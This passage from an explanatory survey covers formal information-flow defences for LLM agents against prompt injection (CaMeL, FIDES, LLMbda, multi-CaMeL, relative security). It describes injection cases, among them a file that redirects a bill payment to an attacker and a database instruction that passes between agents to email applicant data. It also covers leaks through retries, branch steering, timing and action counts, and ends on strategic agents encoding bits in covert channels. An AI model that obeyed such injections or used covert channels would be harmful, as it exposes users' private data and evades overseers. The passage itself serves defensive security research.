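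Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) accept the criticism in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, which extends CaMeL to groups of agents. One of them, Shumailov, also worked on the original. Their version uses the same interpreter, so it has the same flaw. They reply that the flaw doesn't refute their security argument, which is about the design and assumes correct tracking. But they concede that the software may fail to enforce the design where tracking misses a dependency, and they call for a stronger interpreter. The reply is fair, but a company runs the software, so the proof doesn't yet protect it in those cases.

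One remedy is to examine both branches before the program runs, as *SPA* does with its restricted plans. Garby and colleagues instead stop the program as soon as a branch with a secret condition tries to change something public. Fenton's program would then stop at the third line if the secret were true, and finish and publish "false" if it were false. The published value no longer reveals the secret, but an observer can still infer it from whether the program publishes anything. A single run leaks at most one bit this way, which many security theorems permit.

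### Adding up single bits

The permitted bit becomes a problem if someone can run the program again. When a CaMeL plan fails, an ordinary Python loop around the interpreter has the model try again, and the interpreter's labels don't cover that loop. Garby and colleagues note that whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret. A loop that adapts each attempt to the last result could extract the whole secret one bit at a time. CaMeL censors error messages to limit what passes between attempts, but has no proof that this is enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues answer that their version never retries a failed run, so this leak doesn't affect it.

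A set of k yes-or-no answers has at most 2ᵏ combinations, so

I(S; A₁, …, Aₖ | K) ≤ k

The three yes-or-no questions that identify one of eight firms can all be chosen in advance. Someone can number the firms from 0 to 7 in binary and ask about each of the three digits. Twenty answers can distinguish 1,048,576 possibilities, enough to recover any six-digit login code. Badly chosen questions are slower. For example, finding the target by asking about one firm at a time may take seven questions, since the first yields only 0.54 bits on average.

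FIDES's exception for low-capacity answers, which Costa and colleagues describe as a form of declassification or endorsement, is therefore reasonable for a single decision but risky as a standing rule. An agent can make hundreds of calls in one turn, so it could easily collect twenty answers.

The AgentDojo tests never used the exception, so FIDES's perfect score on them provides no evidence about it. Garby and colleagues add that an auditor examining one run can't tell whether an accepted answer was a harmless release or a leak. Any limit on such answers would have to apply across all conversations and count failed attempts. A limit of two would leave the employee with at least two candidates on average, though a lucky guess could still identify the target.

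### A theorem for agents that write code

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents with a stronger guarantee. A program in LLMbda can prompt a model, clear the conversation, or fork it (work in a temporary copy, then discard the copy). Every value and conversation has a label. Code that the model writes runs under the label of the conversation that produced it.

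A programmer can build a quarantined model from these operations by forking the conversation, clearing the copy, and using it to read the restricted text. The main conversation keeps its old label, and the copy's answer carries the label of what the copy read. This weakens Costa and colleagues' objection to noninterference, because the assistant could read the memo in the copy and still book a restaurant afterwards, as long as the booking didn't depend on anything from the copy.

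The theorem, termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, compares probabilities because language models give random answers. Take two inputs that differ only in data the observer may not see. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that the program finishes with the visible result q on the first and second input. Either set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, because the program may run forever or stop at a policy violation. The theorem guarantees that some set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, satisfies

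μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q

This is the same as requiring that the larger of μ(q) and ν(q), added up over all results, comes to no more than 1. Suppose an agent behaves as follows:

| Outcome | Target is Firm 5 | Target is Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies "yes" | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Replies "no" | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Gives no result | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The larger probabilities, 0.5 and 0.5, add up to 1, so the theorem permits this behaviour. If the agent always finished, both columns would have to be identical, and an observer would learn nothing. Garby and colleagues also prove that the distance between the two sets of probabilities (half the sum of their differences) is at most the average chance of getting no result, so an agent that rarely fails to finish can leak little in one run. Here the distance and the average chance are both 0.15, so this agent leaks as much as the bound allows.

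The LLMbda theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that generate and run their own code. CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and the one for FIDES covers a fixed loop. Lean has checked the LLMbda proofs, which apply to the same interpreter that runs the agents. The proofs do not assume that the model behaves well, so the guarantee holds whatever a malicious response makes the interpreter execute.

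They do make other assumptions:

- Someone has labelled every source correctly and put checks on the tools that send data or take consequential actions.
- All data sources are inside the program. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that a better model would include outside tools and data.
- For the proof that the interpreter matches the theory, each response comes independently from a fixed probability distribution given the conversation. A commercial service that changes its model between calls might not satisfy this.
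- An observer sees results and not how long they took.

### Endorsement and the banking test

Strict noninterference also prevents an agent from acting on untrusted data when the user wants it to. LLMbda therefore has an endorsement command. If a value has the label (i, s), with i for integrity and s for confidentiality, endorsing it at the integrity level j gives

(i, s) → (j, s)

The result also keeps any restriction from the conditions under which the command ran. For example, an agent might have a quarantined model sort an email into one of eight categories, then endorse the answer so that it can appear in the subject line of a reply. The email's sender can influence 3 bits of the subject line but can't write their own text there.

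Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement cannot weaken the secrecy guarantee, whatever an attacker puts in the untrusted data. They could define declassification by swapping the secrecy and integrity parts of the label, but the corresponding theorem would then guarantee integrity, not secrecy. A declassified yes-or-no answer about the memo therefore needs a separate argument about how much it reveals.

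Randori, an agent built to test the language, was run on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. It writes a program for each task, tests it on invented data until it works, then runs it once on the real data. The program may endorse data, but the model decides where to do so before it sees any untrusted data. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
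|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori without endorsement | Not reported | 62.5% | 54.2% |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 66.7% | Not reported | 70.8% |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5% | Not reported | 37.5% |

Each agent attempted every task three times. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are about ±19 to 27 percentage points, so the test can't rank Randori against CaMeL with its checks off. The drop when CaMeL's checks are on is larger, but Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and may endorse data that CaMeL's checks would block. Randori's higher score therefore comes partly from permitting more.

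Randori resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the program written for the task would never contain the calls the attacker needed, so labels hardly mattered. Both failures were among the 423 harder runs, which tested the other 47 combinations three times with each of three models. CaMeL with policy checks resisted every attack in the runs that finished.

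Both failures occurred with GPT-5.2 on the same task. The user asked the agent to pay a bill using the instructions in a file, but an attacker had replaced the file's contents with a request to pay the attacker. The agent endorsed the file and made the payment. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees secrecy after endorsement but doesn't guarantee that the endorsed data are genuine. Without endorsement, the program blocked the payment, but it would also have blocked payment of a genuine bill.

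### Letting the data choose the branch

CaMeL's main protection is that untrusted data can't add steps to a plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, which they define as keeping an agent to a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Control-flow integrity permits branch steering, in which untrusted data decides which of the plan's branches the agent takes. The LLMbda theorem would not permit this if the choice changed a result that was supposed to be independent of the untrusted data.

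How much harm an attacker can do by steering a plan depends on its branches. If the plan files an email under "invoices" or "other", an attacker can at worst get the email misfiled. A plan with ten two-way choices in a row has up to 1,024 routes, and the user may have considered only a few. If a secret determines the route, the branching creates an implicit flow, and an outsider who can see the route may learn up to 10 bits about the secret.

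Garby and colleagues found an extreme case while testing CaMeL without its policy checks. The user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so text in the file could trigger any call the agent was able to make. Two attacks succeeded this way, even though the agent followed its plan throughout.

Control-flow integrity can also fail when one secure agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, one to coordinate, one to query a database and one to send notifications. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. An attacker had put an instruction in the database to email the data to them as well. The coordinating agent never showed this instruction to its planner, but its request to the notification agent included the summary, which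 contained the instruction. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a plan that also emailed the attacker.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and keeps the data's labels as it passes from one agent to the next. Across five models, each tested on 949 tasks under attack, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9 per cent of tasks without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded with CaMeL in each agent had crossed from one agent to another, as in the Slack example. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, so its results provide little evidence of what the defence adds.

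These tests used no policies on the data in tool calls, so they measure only whether attackers could change the plan. On AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment, individual CaMeL agents completed 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks on average than undefended ones, and multi-CaMeL lost another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures under either version happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw the data.

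### What an injection adds

Some assistants are supposed to disclose private data. If Alice's assistant tells anyone who requests a meeting when she is free, it fails noninterference even though it is doing what she wants. One solution is to specify what the agent may release. Let δ(s) be the permitted information about a secret s. Two secrets with the same δ(s) must then look the same to the observer, so the most the observer can learn on average is the entropy of δ(S). If the assistant may reveal only whether the takeover target is in Lyon, where two of the eight firms are based, that limit is about 0.81 bits.

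Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, objects that someone has to write such a policy for every task, and that the policy doesn't isolate what an injection adds. He instead proposes relative security, which compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and checks but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can tell two secrets apart through it, the attacker could also tell them apart through the reference agent, possibly by sending a different email.

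By this standard, an injected instruction to send Alice's calendar is harmless because the attacker could have obtained the same information with an honest meeting request. Following an instruction to send her password reset code would be a leak, since no email would make the reference agent send it.

Dongol used Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking proofs, to reach verdicts on 25 small example agents. Several of them concern a fence, a rule that takes tools away from the agent:

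| Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Summarises an email and can still fetch web pages | Leaks |
| Loses the web tool when it reads the email | Relatively secure |
| Reads the email, then a secret, then gives up the sending tool | Leaks |
| Reads the email, gives up the sending tool, then reads the secret | Can leak data already in memory |
| Gives up the sending tool before reading the email | Relatively secure |

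Under the general theorem behind the secure fences, an agent is relatively secure if its first untrusted read permanently removes every tool an injection could call. The theorem holds for any plan, but it assumes that each injection makes a single call, that the attacker cannot see refusals, and that the model's decision about when to obey does not depend on the secret. A support agent that handles one email after another needs its tools back, and Dongol shows that returning them while the old email is still in the context reopens the leak. Starting a new conversation before returning the tools avoids this.

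These controls act on channels, and the theorem shows what they can achieve when they are timed correctly. But it limits only the leakage that injections add. An assistant whose ordinary plan sends the target's name to a supplier therefore counts as relatively secure, as does one whose tools are all blocked.

The standard can also accept an injection that reveals far more than the ordinary task. Suppose an assistant is approved to tell an outsider whether one firm of his choice is the target. One question gives him 0.54 bits on average. If an injection makes the assistant send the target's name, he gets all 3 bits. Relative security accepts this because he could have distinguished any two firms by asking about one of them. Dongol's stricter version, uniform relative security, rejects it by fixing the outsider's question without regard to the secret. A company that wants to limit the number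 of bits disclosed needs this version or a separate limit on disclosure.

### Timing, counts and errors

An observer can learn private information from the timing of an agent's actions, even if every message is harmless. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves the exact text of a reply, and a check allows the agent to send that text once and nothing else. An injected instruction tells the agent to send some private data just before the planned reply. If the data match the approved text, the check allows the call and the reply leaves one step early. Otherwise, the check blocks the call and the reply leaves on time. The attacker receives the same message in both cases, but can learn from its timing whether the data match. The agent is relatively secure against an attacker who sees only the messages and their order, but not against one who also sees their timing.

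The number of actions can reveal a secret too. Suppose the assistant looks up a public exchange rate once for each of the target's foreign subsidiaries. If each of the eight firms has a different number of subsidiaries, an outsider who counts the requests learns all 3 bits, even though no request names a firm. A loop that can run between 0 and n times may reveal up to log₂(n + 1) bits. Dongol's basic attacker model can miss such leaks because it compares only runs in which the same number of messages arrives between reads.

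Errors are a third source of leaks. A visible refusal shows that a check failed, and a crash may depend on a hidden value. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and network packet length from their model, so FIDES's proof covers neither.

Design choices can narrow some of these channels. An agent that always makes the largest number of requests it could need reveals nothing through the count, but wastes most of them. If the agent releases each reply at one of four fixed times, its timing carries at most 2 bits. With one fixed time it carries none, but every user waits as long as the slowest request takes. Randori's practice runs let the model fix some errors in its program using messages that contain no real data, but an error in the final run can still reveal something by stopping the run.

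In 1973, Lampson called the underlying difficulty the confinement problem, which is how to let a program work on private data without letting it pass the data to anyone else. He included covert channels, which are not meant for communication, such as a program's effect on how busy a shared computer is. The usual response has been to list such channels and reduce how much information each can carry. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may not be enough as agents become more strategic and communicate in more complex ways. An agent that chooses its own words, tools and order of work can encode a bit in many harmless-looking ways, and a list of known channels may not include the one it uses.
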